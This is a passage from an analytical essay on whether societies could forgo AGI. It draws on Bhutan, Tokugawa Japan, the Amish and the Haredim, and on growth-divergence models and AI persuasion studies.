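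Even a finished data centre would do little to keep people at home. If it used 100 megawatts continuously and paid 5 US cents a kilowatt-hour, Bhutan would earn about $44 million a year from the electricity, or about $55 per resident. But data centres employ few people once built, and a nurse deciding whether to move to Perth would compare wages there with wages at home.

### Absorption or adaptation

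Bhutan's lifting of its television ban was a small case of absorption by policy reversal, if contact with the outside world led to it. That seems likely, since videotapes and satellite dishes had already made people familiar with foreign programmes. But the king was also modernising the country for his own reasons, and voters did not force the decision.

The rest looks more like adaptation. Bhutan never promised to forgo AI or foreign investment, so hosting a data centre breaks no rule. It still charges the tourist fee, its constitution still requires forest on at least 60 per cent of the land, and the state still measures happiness. Gelephu resembles Dejima in that both are places at the edge of the country set aside for dealing with foreigners. But the shoguns built Dejima to keep foreigners away from the Japanese, whereas Bhutan wants its own young people to move to Gelephu. If most of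 them did, Gelephu's way of life would become the ordinary one.

Emigration is the more serious threat to Bhutan's policies because it removes the people who uphold them. Teachers, who pass on the national language and the values behind Gross National Happiness, are leaving in large numbers. The government seems aware of this, and in 2024 it began a national service for 18-year-olds that combines three months of military training with courses meant to build character and a shared national identity. Whether Bhutan has adapted will depend on whether enough people stay to run the country without foreign staff, and whether the rules in Gelephu spread to the rest of it.

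### How the two states compare

| | Tokugawa Japan | Bhutan |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Forbidden on pain of death from 1635 to 1866 | Largely free |
| Income gap | Britain a little under twice as rich in 1600, over three times in 1850 | Australia four or five times as rich, allowing for lower prices in Bhutan |
| Protection | The sea, until steam warships | India's army |
| What changed the policy | Threat of naval attack | Royal decisions, then emigration |

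The British figures come from the economist Angus Maddison. Most Japanese could not have known about the gap, and their nearest neighbours, Korea and China, were not much richer. Bhutan's people can see a much richer country on their phones, and that country will admit their graduates. Japan therefore never faced the same pressure. Its two centuries of seclusion show that a closed border can hold when few people have a reason to cross it, but they are weaker evidence about a border between a society and neighbours with AGI.

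Bhutan is closer to a peaceful order, because India deters attack. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, India is bound by treaty to defend Bhutan and accounts for more than 80 per cent of its trade. This dependence gives India leverage. In 2013, soon after Bhutan's prime minister had met his Chinese counterpart, India withdrew its subsidies on the cooking gas and kerosene it sold to Bhutan. Their prices doubled just before a general election, which the governing party lost, although other issues also affected the vote. Some commentators took the withdrawal as a warning. India has not used this leverage against any Bhutanese restriction on technology, but a society that relies on one neighbour for its defence would find it hard to refuse that neighbour's AI.

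## The Amish and other communities that choose their technologies

Unlike Tokugawa Japan and Bhutan, which could turn people back at a border, the Amish live among people who own cars, televisions and smartphones. Their churches come from the Anabaptists, a radical wing of the sixteenth-century Reformation, and members regard some separation from the society around them as a religious duty. About 421,200 Amish people, including children, lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), compiled by Elizabethtown College's Young Center.

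### How a district decides on a device

No central authority decides for all the Amish. Each of the 3,285 church districts, usually 20 to 40 households, has its own Ordnung, a set of rules that members mostly pass on by word of mouth. They affirm it twice a year, before the spring and autumn communions, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. A bishop can delay a question or let a new habit spread, but he cannot decide alone, because every baptised man and woman has an equal vote.

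The historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that the twice-yearly review mostly confirms old customs. New devices tend to enter through gaps in the rules. For example, a district may forbid telephones in the home without saying how far away they have to be, so somebody puts one in his workshop. The neighbours watch for some months, and then the district either gets used to it or asks him to take it out.

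The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to the community. They fear that some technology would speed their assimilation into the surrounding society, though they do not think technology evil in itself, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*. A car would let family members scatter every day and lead separate lives. Mains electricity would make it easy to plug in any appliance, so most groups use batteries and bottled gas for the few things they have approved. Many districts let members use technologies they may not own, such as cars, but a man who hires a neighbour to drive him has to ask and pay each time. The rules are strictest in schools, a little looser at home and loosest on distant building sites.

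The Amish reached one such compromise over the telephone. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then disconnected them all in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. But people still needed to make some calls, so families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops, and some still advertise half an hour in the early morning as the best time to call.

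The question came up again in the 1990s, when Amish builders began using mobile phones on sites that had no telephone lines. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems describes one settlement's answer, the black-box phone. It is a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A building crew shares it, everyone nearby can hear the call, and it cannot send texts or reach the internet. The ministers hoped it would persuade members to give up their own mobile phones.

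### Devices that members can hide

Allen Hoover, a Mennonite who lives near Ephrata in Lancaster County, has sold computers without internet access to Amish and Mennonite businesses for about twenty years. He guesses he sells 400 a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026). Some communities banned the machines as too close to ordinary computers. More often, he said, communities adopted them, wanted more programs than he would allow, made their own versions and gradually moved on to the internet. In those places, the offline computers seem to have led people towards the internet use they were meant to avoid.

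Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones even though their church forbade it. She does not regard this as hypocrisy, because members discuss such choices with their families and churches and adapt the tools to their values. In *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of her book for Anabaptist World, the historian of religion David Weaver-Zercher likens this to saying that a son respects the rules because he breaks them only when his father isn't looking. He also describes an unspoken bargain in which ministers preach against smartphones but rarely stop business owners from using them. He still expects the Amish to come to terms with smartphones, but in 2017 the psychologist Charles Jantzi feared that social media would undermine values integral to their culture.

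Limits on smartphones are harder to enforce than limits on cars, because a phone is easier to hide. Hoover expects a "big split" among the Lancaster Amish over smartphones. A split need not end the restrictions, since the stricter side could keep its rule and have fewer members who resent it, though its members could still hide phones.

### The price of leaving

Young Amish people decide for themselves, in their late teens or early twenties, whether to become members by accepting baptism and vowing to obey the Ordnung. Those who decline lose some contact with their family and some of its support. Members who later leave face excommunication and shunning, which often cut them off from family and community completely, though some Amish groups are much stricter about this than others.

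Shunning restricts exit without police by penalising members who leave. It resembles a service bond, because members agree to the terms beforehand, when they are baptised. But a nineteen-year-old whose relatives are all Amish and whose schooling ended at fourteen may see few alternatives to baptism. The baptismal vow is better evidence of consent than being born in a country, but the lack of alternatives weakens it.

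The rule also gives anyone with doubts a reason to leave before baptism, so those who later vote on the Ordnung mostly wanted to stay. Half-hearted members leave in a similar way in Iannaccone's model of strict churches.

### Why fewer young people left

Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used a 1993 church directory to find out what had become of 3,768 adult children of Amish families in the Geauga settlement in north-eastern Ohio. The share who were no longer Amish had fallen steeply:

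| Born | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–47 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–57 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–67 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The oldest group has only 181 people, and some of the youngest may have left later, though most who leave do so as young adults. Greksa and Korbin also counted some people as having left because their parents gave no information about them. But a separate study of the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana found a similar fall, from about 18 to 5 per cent, between 1920 and 1969.

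Between 1973 and 1993, the Amish of Geauga came to work much more among outsiders. The share of male household heads who farmed fell from 31 to 17 per cent, and the share who worked in factories, the lumber trade or construction rose from 48 to 60 per cent. Many scholars had expected such work to draw the young away.

Greksa and Korbin suggest several reasons why it did not. Parents may have become better at passing on their values. The outside world had changed faster than the Amish had, so plain dress and buggies set them apart more and strengthened their sense of identity. Young people who worked with outsiders could also compare the two ways of life, and most preferred their own. Joseph Donnermeyer, who studies Amish population growth, told The Washington Times (2012) that the share accepting baptism was about as high as it could go, and he also pointed to a widening gap in ways of life.

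Outside jobs multiplied in Geauga while leaving became rarer, which counts against the closure argument and favours the view that people stay because they value the life. But wage work also removed a reason to leave. Greksa and Korbin think that wage earners in Geauga generally made more than farmers. Wage earners also needed only 2 to 4 acres for their horses, compared with the 40 to 60 a farmer needed, so they could settle near their parents.

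Leaving also became harder in one respect, because a young person with eight years of schooling was at a growing disadvantage outside. About a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940, and two-thirds had by 1980. The figures do not distinguish people who stayed for this reason from people who stayed because they were content.

An older study of the Lancaster settlement, by Julia Ericksen and colleagues, found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times more likely to leave than the children of farmers. They thought farmers had been better able to save money to buy land for their children. In Geauga, Greksa and Korbin found that 23 per cent of non-farming families had had at least one child leave the Amish, against 15 per cent of farming families. But that gap came from men in unusual or unclear jobs, as the share was only 13 per cent among factory and lumber workers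 and 12 per cent among builders. Greksa and Korbin could not tell whether the two settlements really differed or whether times had changed. In Lancaster many men took wage work only until they could afford a farm, while in Geauga no occupation seemed to carry special prestige. Wage work may lead more children to leave where people see it as a failure to get a farm.

### Whether one departure leads to the next

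In Geauga, at least one younger sibling left in 60 per cent of families where the first-born had left, compared with 15 per cent where the first-born had stayed. An older brother who has left can show his siblings what leaving involves and help them move, or the siblings may have reacted alike to the same parents. Only 22 of the 674 families with adult children had four or more leave, but those families accounted for over a third of everyone who left.

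Greksa and Korbin also report that a child was 4 to 19 times more likely to leave if the next-older sibling had left. The top of that range must be too high, because their figures for every birth order add up to all 674 families, although only 241 had a seventh child who had reached adulthood. Counting only those 241 families lowers the ratio for seventh children from 19 to about 6.

With the same correction for second to seventh children together, about 32 per cent left after the next-older sibling had left, and about 6 per cent otherwise. If influence explained the whole 26-point difference, each departure would directly cause about a quarter of another on average, or about a third counting the further departures that followed. For an exodus to feed on itself, as in the closure argument, each departure must directly cause at least one more. Cousins and friends may add to the effect, but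 within these families it was far below that level.

### The arithmetic of retention

As with Hanson's insular subcultures, growth depends on the number of children per woman multiplied by the share who stay. Half of that product is the size of the next generation relative to this one. Converts add little to growth. Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff counted only 154 in nearly a century, according to the blog Amish America.

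The Young Center estimates that Amish families have five or more children on average and that 85 per cent or more of those children stay Amish. At the lower end of both estimates, 4.25 adults replace every two parents, so each generation is about 2.1 times as large as the last. A retention rate of 40 per cent, or two children in five, would keep the population steady. Even in the generation that lost 30 per cent of its young, five children per woman would have made the next generation 1.75 times as large.

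| Children per woman | Retention needed to keep numbers steady | Next generation at 85% retention, relative to this one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 2.55 |
| 5 | 40% | 2.13 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.85 |
| 1.66 | Impossible | 0.71 |

The bottom row uses recent fertility in the United States. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) compares this with just over six children per Amish woman. A society with American fertility and Amish retention would shrink to about 35 per cent of its size after three generations. To hold its numbers, it would have to recruit newcomers equal to 29 per cent of each generation, and they would have to accept the restraint too. Even if nobody ever left, it would fall to 57 per cent, so high retention alone cannot sustain a low-fertility society.

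Amish fertility is falling, but slowly. Greksa (2021), in *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement*, estimates that it fell by about 1.7 births per woman in Geauga between 1924 and 2014. If fertility kept falling at that pace and 85 per cent of children stayed in the community, a community starting at six children per woman would keep growing for nearly two centuries.

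Strictness does not seem to slow growth. *Amish Population Pyramids* (Colyer, Stein and colleagues, 2022) compared the age structure of three groups in Holmes County, Ohio. The strict Andy Weaver group and the Old Order had the large share of children typical of fast growth, while the more accommodating New Order was close to zero growth. This fits Iannaccone's model, but age structure alone does not show whether the New Order lost more of its young people or had fewer children.

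### What the host state supplies

Hanson expects Amish-like groups to have trouble running an entire economy, and the protected-enclave claim is that they don't have to because their host societies do it for them. The Amish forbid members to join the military, so others defend them. They sell furniture, buildings and farm produce to outsiders, and buy shop tools and gas appliances that outsiders make. Stone and colleagues describe them as largely integrated into modern health care but not into higher education, so they use hospitals but train almost no doctors of their own. Members of the strictest groups will not speak into a telephone, so they ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them.

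The host state also exempts the Amish from some of its laws. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school beyond the eighth grade, which ends at about age fourteen. The state had fined three fathers $5 each. The court accepted that high school would endanger the Amish way of life by exposing teenagers to worldly values while they were learning adult roles in the community. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had not heard from two of the three teenagers. The ruling protects the Amish way of life, but it also leaves young people with fewer qualifications if they want to leave.

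Other exemptions took longer. In 1965 Congress let self-employed Amish opt out of Social Security, the state pension scheme, if they gave up its benefits. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to extend this exemption to an Amish employer and his workers, and Congress did not cover such cases until 1988. The Amish rarely vote and could not have forced any of these concessions, so they rely on judges and legislators who do not share their restraint to accommodate it.

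### Generative AI in Holmes County

*Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, Erik German's May 2026 report in New York Magazine, describes a family of Amish business owners in Holmes County. Their congregation forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. Ian Wengerd, who owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff, told the magazine that he began testing ChatGPT soon after it came out. His company works for state and federal agencies as well as private customers, and he said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Amish firms in the county use generative AI to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets, according to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*.

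The pressure on Wengerd comes through trade. He has to answer at the pace his customers and competitors set, although nobody outside the community objects to its rules. He depends on digital tools in general, and AI is only the newest of them.

His relative Lewis Wengerd reached the same technology through a device that his church already allowed. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts that he needed information about an excavating machine and had no computer at hand, so he called ChatGPT from his flip phone. The congregation had not voted to let members use AI on their phones, but a rule about devices could not keep the service out once OpenAI had opened a telephone line.

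Very few Amish people seem to have tried generative AI. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that under 10 per cent of those have tried it. In a settlement of around 40,000, that means at most 2,000 people, or 5 per cent. His figures are guesses, and they include anyone who has tried it even once. Amish America also questions whether they account for young people, some of whom have easier access to smartphones.

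Limits on where technology may be used still work for the people German interviewed. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman, said he could not lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he had only horses and chickens to attend to. These Amish businesses use AI, so they are poor evidence that a community can forgo it. They are better evidence that a community can keep a technology at work and out of the home, at least while few members use it and it is only a few years old.

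### Filtered phones among the Haredim

Israel's Haredim have relied more on telephone companies to help enforce limits on phone use. Since the mid-2000s a committee of rabbis has certified "kosher" phones, which make calls but cannot send texts or open the internet. The companies give these phones recognisable numbers, so a school can tell from a parent's number whether the family has complied. People who need the internet for work use filtered smartphones and computers.

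The black-box phone relies on workmates who can hear the call, while the kosher phone needs a company to withhold the service, as OpenAI did when Italy blocked ChatGPT. The Haredi method can cover far more people but needs the host state's cooperation. In 2022 Israel's communications minister moved to let customers take their kosher numbers to ordinary phones, which would have ended the schools' check, and the next government set about reversing the change. Two-thirds of Haredim now use the internet despite the system, though some do so through filters, so the figure overstates how far the restraint has weakened.

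### What a state could copy

The Amish population is a little over half that of Bhutan, which has to staff its own hospitals, schools, army and courts. An Amish builder earns an American wage without leaving his church, so the income gap that draws Bhutan's nurses and teachers to Australia hardly affects him. People in a state that forgoes a major technology could have the same arrangement only if they worked across the border every day, as East Berliners did before 1961.

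A state would also struggle to copy this enforcement. In an Amish group of about thirty households, members can see each other's barns and discuss doubtful cases. A country of two million people, with three people per household, would need some 22,000 such groups, each with the power to expel members. Most citizens would find that intolerable, and people expelled from a group would still live in the country and vote.

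Governments could adopt some of the Amish method. They could limit a technology by place, keeping it out of schools and homes but allowing it in factories, and require parliament to review the limits every few years. Ems warns against copying the Amish model wholesale, but she thinks others could borrow the habit of asking together what a device would displace. Regular review carries a risk, though, because rules that are easy to change can loosen a great deal over time. Factory work was once grounds for excommunication, and it is now one of the most common ways for Amish men in Geauga to make a living.

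A country could also let its regions set different rules. In Greksa and Korbin's directory, 8.5 per cent of the adult children had moved to another Amish settlement and 8.3 per cent had left the Amish. Some movers wanted cheaper land, but Greksa and Korbin suggest that others wanted a stricter or looser Ordnung. Families with a child who had left the Amish were also about twice as likely to have one in another settlement, so moving may let some dissatisfied people stay Amish.

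Amish people who leave can settle in the next town without a visa, because they are already citizens. Because leaving is this easy, those who remain are more likely to be committed. A state that forgoes a technology cannot count on its neighbours to take in people who dislike the rule, and those who stay can vote to repeal it.

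## Whether these pressures would be enough after AGI

The Amish have kept their rules in a country whose income per head grows by about 2 per cent a year. A society that forgoes AGI might have neighbours whose income grows several times as fast and whose machines can talk to its members by telephone. In a peaceful order those neighbours could not invade, so its restraint would end only if trade, emigration, capital flight, smuggling and cultural pull became strong enough.

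### How quickly the gap would open

Suppose two societies start with the same income per head, and the restraining one grows by 2 per cent a year. If the adopting one grows by 10 per cent, the ratio of their incomes after *n* years is (1.10/1.02)ⁿ, which reaches about 4.5 in twenty years. The ratio depends heavily on the adopting society's growth rate:

| Growth in the adopting society | Ratio after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
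|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10% a year | 2.1 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| 30% a year | 11 | 128 | about 1,450 |

Leicht's American insiders treated 5 per cent as a minimum, and economists who write about "explosive" growth usually mean 30 per cent or more.

Earlier cases suggest what effect these ratios would have. At 10 per cent growth, the adopting society would be 1.4 times as rich as the restraining one after four and a half years, which is about the largest pay gap that Bhutanese planning to emigrate would have accepted to stay at home. It would be twice as rich after nine years, roughly the gap between the two Germanies in 1989. After twenty years the gap would resemble the one between Bhutan and Australia, though the restraining society would itself have become almost 50 per cent richer.

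An emigrant's gain would grow more slowly if the owners of the machines received most of the income. Suppose the adopting society paid everyone a basic income equal to a third of its output per head. That payment would be smaller than the restraining society's average income for the first fourteen years, and would take about nineteen years to reach 1.4 times that average. An adopting society that shared its income more equally would therefore draw people away much sooner.

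Nobody has evidence of how fast economies would grow after AGI, and most economists do not expect a great acceleration. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its AI per person already rises strongly with national income, and that Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would predict. The company warns that the gap between rich and poor countries, which has recently narrowed, could widen again as a result, but heavy early use does not by itself mean faster growth.

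### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative, asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Under ordinary growth it could not. If American output is eight times British output and both double every thirty years, the ratio stays at eight. Davidson expects AGI to change this because a country could spend its output on building more machine workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation

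*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. At any moment the growth rate equals *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country produces 60 units and starts out growing at 6 per cent a year, while the rest of the world produces 40 and starts out growing at 4 per cent, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The leader would have 69 per cent of world output after ten years, 86 per cent after fifteen and 93 per cent after sixteen. Its output would become infinite in the seventeenth year, so physical limits would have to stop the process before then.

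The first objection Davidson considers is trade. Countries that trade grow as one economy, so if the United States, with about a quarter of world output, grew separately, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

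The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson replies that the leading country would still be ahead, could separate gradually, and might accept briefly slower growth, perhaps for only a few weeks, in return for lasting dominance.

He finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer, because other countries can copy what the leader has to invent. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and the new robots would largely be made there. He concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.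 He thinks such an effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Diffusion protects a restraining society much less than it protects an ordinary laggard. Laggards catch up by copying the leader's technology, and a restraining society has decided not to copy the most important part, though it could still copy results such as a new drug or a better battery. The 50 per cent threshold does not protect it either, since a society that keeps growing at 2 per cent falls behind fast-growing neighbours however large it started.

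*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion without the threshold. It models two blocs that both want AGI, one with a head start of three months to two years. The leader's advantage in the quality of its AI tends to fade at a rate *a* as the other bloc copies it, and its advantage in how widely it uses AI fades at a rate *b*. But use generates experience that improves quality, at a rate *c*, and better quality encourages more use, at a rate *d*. When there are enough chips for everyone, the lead grows by itself if *c* × *d* is greater than *a* × *b*. If both advantages would fade by 20 per cent a year, *a* × *b* is 0.04, so the lead would grow if *c* and *d* were each 0.25 and fade if they were each 0.15.

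The blocs converged in about a fifth of the 4,000 simulations. Between 39 and 62 per cent of runs led to a hundredfold income gap within twenty years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital moved. These shares depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the rate at which a technological lead fades or reinforces itself. Sytsma sampled evenly from that range, and about five-eighths of it made the lead reinforce itself. Runs with a self-reinforcing lead produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps, while only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs produced one. The simulations are therefore good evidence of what follows if AI speeds up its own improvement, but not of how likely that is.

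Davidson's and Sytsma's analyses disagree about trade more than about AI. Davidson's threshold exists because excluded countries can trade with each other, whereas Sytsma's two blocs exchange only capital. Sytsma also stresses that economic dominance, as he defines it, does not mean the leader can force anyone to do anything. His follower is trying to keep up, but a society that chooses restraint is not, so what matters to it is what it would lose if the gap grew wide.

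### What a society loses if its neighbours leave it alone

Growth abroad reduces a restraining society's influence over trade rules and technical standards, and its ability to compete for things in fixed supply, such as land, even though it does not in itself make the society poorer. Suppose a farm costs ten years of the average local income, and foreigners are willing to spend ten years of their own income on it. Once foreigners earn 4.5 times as much as locals, they can offer 45 years of local income, and young couples at home can no longer buy land. A government can easily prevent this by restricting foreign purchases. Denmark has long required most foreigners who do not live there to get permission before buying a holiday home.

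The society could also lose the chance to reverse its choice. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so most of it can be used only from space. Davidson argues that a country far ahead in technology could claim the resources of space and so make a temporary lead permanent. Later generations might want those resources even if the people who first went without them were content.

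Some losses would instead fall on the societies that adopt AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay about worst cases, Carvalho (2025) suggests that people who compete with AI may stop learning difficult skills, so that human ability declines. If he is right, a society that forgoes AI would keep good teachers and surgeons while its neighbours lost theirs. He also fears that AI companies could halt work in a foreign country by withdrawing their machine workers, but a society that employed none would be immune.

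He sees the cultural devastation of indigenous peoples under colonialism as the closest precedent. It is weak evidence about a peaceful order, because colonists took land by force, and nobody can separate the effects of those seizures from the effects of contact alone.

### Living beside AGI without running it

A restraining society could buy solar panels, vaccines and other products that AGI had designed without running any AI itself. Advice would be a harder case. Davidson expects American AI systems to instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots with the machines they already have. He thinks the factory owners might keep most of the gain if several AI companies competed for the business. Companies could make the same offer to factories in a restraining society, where a foreman could get the instructions by telephone without importing a forbidden machine. The offer would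 become more tempting as the advice improved. A society that accepted it widely would have lost its restraint by coming to depend on AI, even if no AI ever ran on its territory.

A restraining country would also have to pay for its imports. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may undercut countries that developed by selling cheap labour. Minerals might hold their value better. Suppose the country earns a tenth of its income from copper, and that its copper income grows by 10 per cent a year along with foreign demand while the rest grows by 2 per cent. After twenty years its total income would have doubled, and its neighbours would be 3.3 times as rich. If all its income had grown by 2 per cent, it would have risen by half, and its neighbours would be 4.5 times as rich. This assumes that the neighbours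 neither find a substitute for copper nor mine it somewhere else.

Foreign shares would also help, though less than one might expect. If the country began with a fund worth one year's national income, and each year earned 12 per cent on it and spent 2 per cent of it, the spending would add about 9 per cent to its other income after twenty years. By then the fund would be worth four and a half years of that income. The adopting states could tax or freeze the fund, so their leverage would increase as it grew.

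A society could take a middle course and allow AI that helps people but not AI that replaces them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared a "Tool World" of this kind with an "Agent World", in which AI systems do the work of employees and researchers and can copy themselves. The comparison assumes that the agents are safe and that each world is a single economy without foreign trade. In 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World, and Agent World's economy ended up about 3.6 times as large on average. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average, and the median growth rates imply a ratio of about 1.7.

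Tools raised growth by just 0.2 percentage points over an economy with no AI. On these assumptions, a society that allowed only tools would fall behind almost as fast as one that refused AI altogether. The tools would still improve diagnoses and translations, which might remove one of the strongest reasons for repeal. By Sytsma's estimate, the safety or other benefits of staying with tools would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of national output to make up for the growth forgone by 2045. A society that valued its way of life that highly could reasonably accept the loss. But inspectors would have to enforce a limit on what software does, and an update could quickly turn a tool into an agent.

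### Persuasion on purpose

In East Germany, visits from relatives seem to have weakened loyalty more than Western television did. An AI system can answer questions as a visiting relative could, but it can also hold a million conversations at once. A company that wants customers could direct it at one country's voters.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. In the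 last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI seems to have been more persuasive than human debaters because it wrote more. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, against 54 for a debater, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims predicted how much people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did.

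When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. A single campaign is therefore a poor way to change a culture, but it may be a good way to win a vote held soon afterward. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. If 60 per cent of voters supported a ban on AGI, and a campaign in the final week was as effective at turning them against it, the campaign would have to reach more than a third of the ban's supporters to reverse the result. This probably overstates the danger, because voters would also hear replies from the other side, and many would not talk to a machine for fourteen minutes unless someone paid them.

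Changing people's stated views may also not change their behaviour. In the two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI persuaded people to sign real petitions and give money, but its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. Neither paper tested whether AI can persuade people to give up a way of life, so the claim that cultural attraction could become far stronger has some support but remains unproven.

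A restraining society could defend itself by keeping chatbots out, although some Amish people reached ChatGPT with an ordinary phone call. It could require foreign services to write at human speed, which removed the advantage in the experiment, but only suppliers who wanted its business would comply. It could also teach people how such systems work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a short exercise in which people played the part of an AI model in training cut the odds of persuasion by about 40 per cent. If half the people would otherwise have been persuaded, about 37 per cent still would be. The result was only narrowly statistically significant.

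### An enclave, a small state and a large bloc

The same pressures would affect societies that forgo technologies differently depending on their size. In the table, italics mark what earlier cases show, and the other entries are arguments.

| Channel | Enclave in a host state | Small state | Large bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | *Customers set the pace of work* | A few suppliers control vital goods | Makes most of what it needs |
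| Talent flight | *Leaving is easy, but births exceed losses* | *Graduates leave for much higher pay* | Specialists leave, most people stay |
| Capital flight | Most wealth is in land and workshops | Savings leave unless the state taxes or bans the transfer | *Firms stay and lobby for looser rules* |
| Smuggling | *Members can hide phones* | Too few inspectors to search every device | Suppliers obey the rules to keep the market |
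| Cultural pull | *Most of the young stay despite daily contact* | *Relatives abroad describe a richer life* | Each national election can reopen the question |

Trade would be the first of these pressures to constrain an enclave, as it already has been for the Amish manufacturers of Holmes County who use AI to keep up with their customers. After AGI, outsiders might not need Amish labour at all. A market for handmade goods could replace some of the lost income, as could land bought before prices rose.

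A basic income from the host state could help support the community, but it might also make it easier for young people to leave, since someone who left at nineteen with eight years of schooling would no longer need a job. The enclave could lose many more people than it does now without shrinking, because with five children per woman it keeps its numbers even if only 40 per cent of them stay. The Amish record supports this estimate, but nobody has seen how a basic income would affect retention.

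In a small state, emigration would probably be the first of these pressures to become serious, especially in the years before AGI, while adopting societies still needed foreign talent. The best evidence comes from Bhutan and suggests that, if Bhutanese attitudes are typical, the state could keep its nurses and teachers by paying them about 70 per cent of what they could earn abroad. With foreign pay at 4.5 times the ordinary local wage, they would need 3.2 times that wage. If these professions made up 5 per cent of the workforce, the extra pay would add 11 per cent to the national wage bill, and the cost would rise as the pay gap widened.

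If adopting societies later closed their borders, medicine would probably become the strongest pressure. A state without AGI could send seriously ill patients abroad for treatment, as the Amish use outside hospitals, and pay with income from minerals or foreign shares. That would keep AGI out of daily life, but patients would depend on the goodwill of neighbouring countries. The state would be safer if several countries could treat its patients than if it had to rely on one rich neighbour.

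A large bloc could probably withstand emigration and trade threats for decades. It would be more vulnerable politically, because its firms would stay and lobby, and one member government might abandon the shared policy. The EU's delay of its AI rules is mild evidence of this, as industry won some concessions but the law survived. Size would not keep the bloc ahead economically. If it began with 60 per cent of world output and grew by 2 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 10 per cent, the rest would overtake it in under six years.

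The bloc has some bargaining power in those early years, while adopting countries still need its factories and chip-making machines. Sytsma (2026) simulated a follower that imposed tight controls on chips and supply chains once the leader was five times as rich. The controls usually kept the leader from becoming a hundred times as rich if AI was not improving itself, but did so only about one time in eight if it was.

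The bloc could use that strength to seek an agreement under which everyone slowed down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) bases such an agreement on each side's fear of falling behind the other. It defines "catch-up time" as the number of months a leader could halt and still be ahead. A bloc that led in AI could pause for that long without an agreement, but it would eventually lose any lead if it kept refusing the technology. If an agreement held the adopting countries to 4 per cent growth, they would be about 1.5 times as rich as the bloc after twenty years, instead of 4.5 times.
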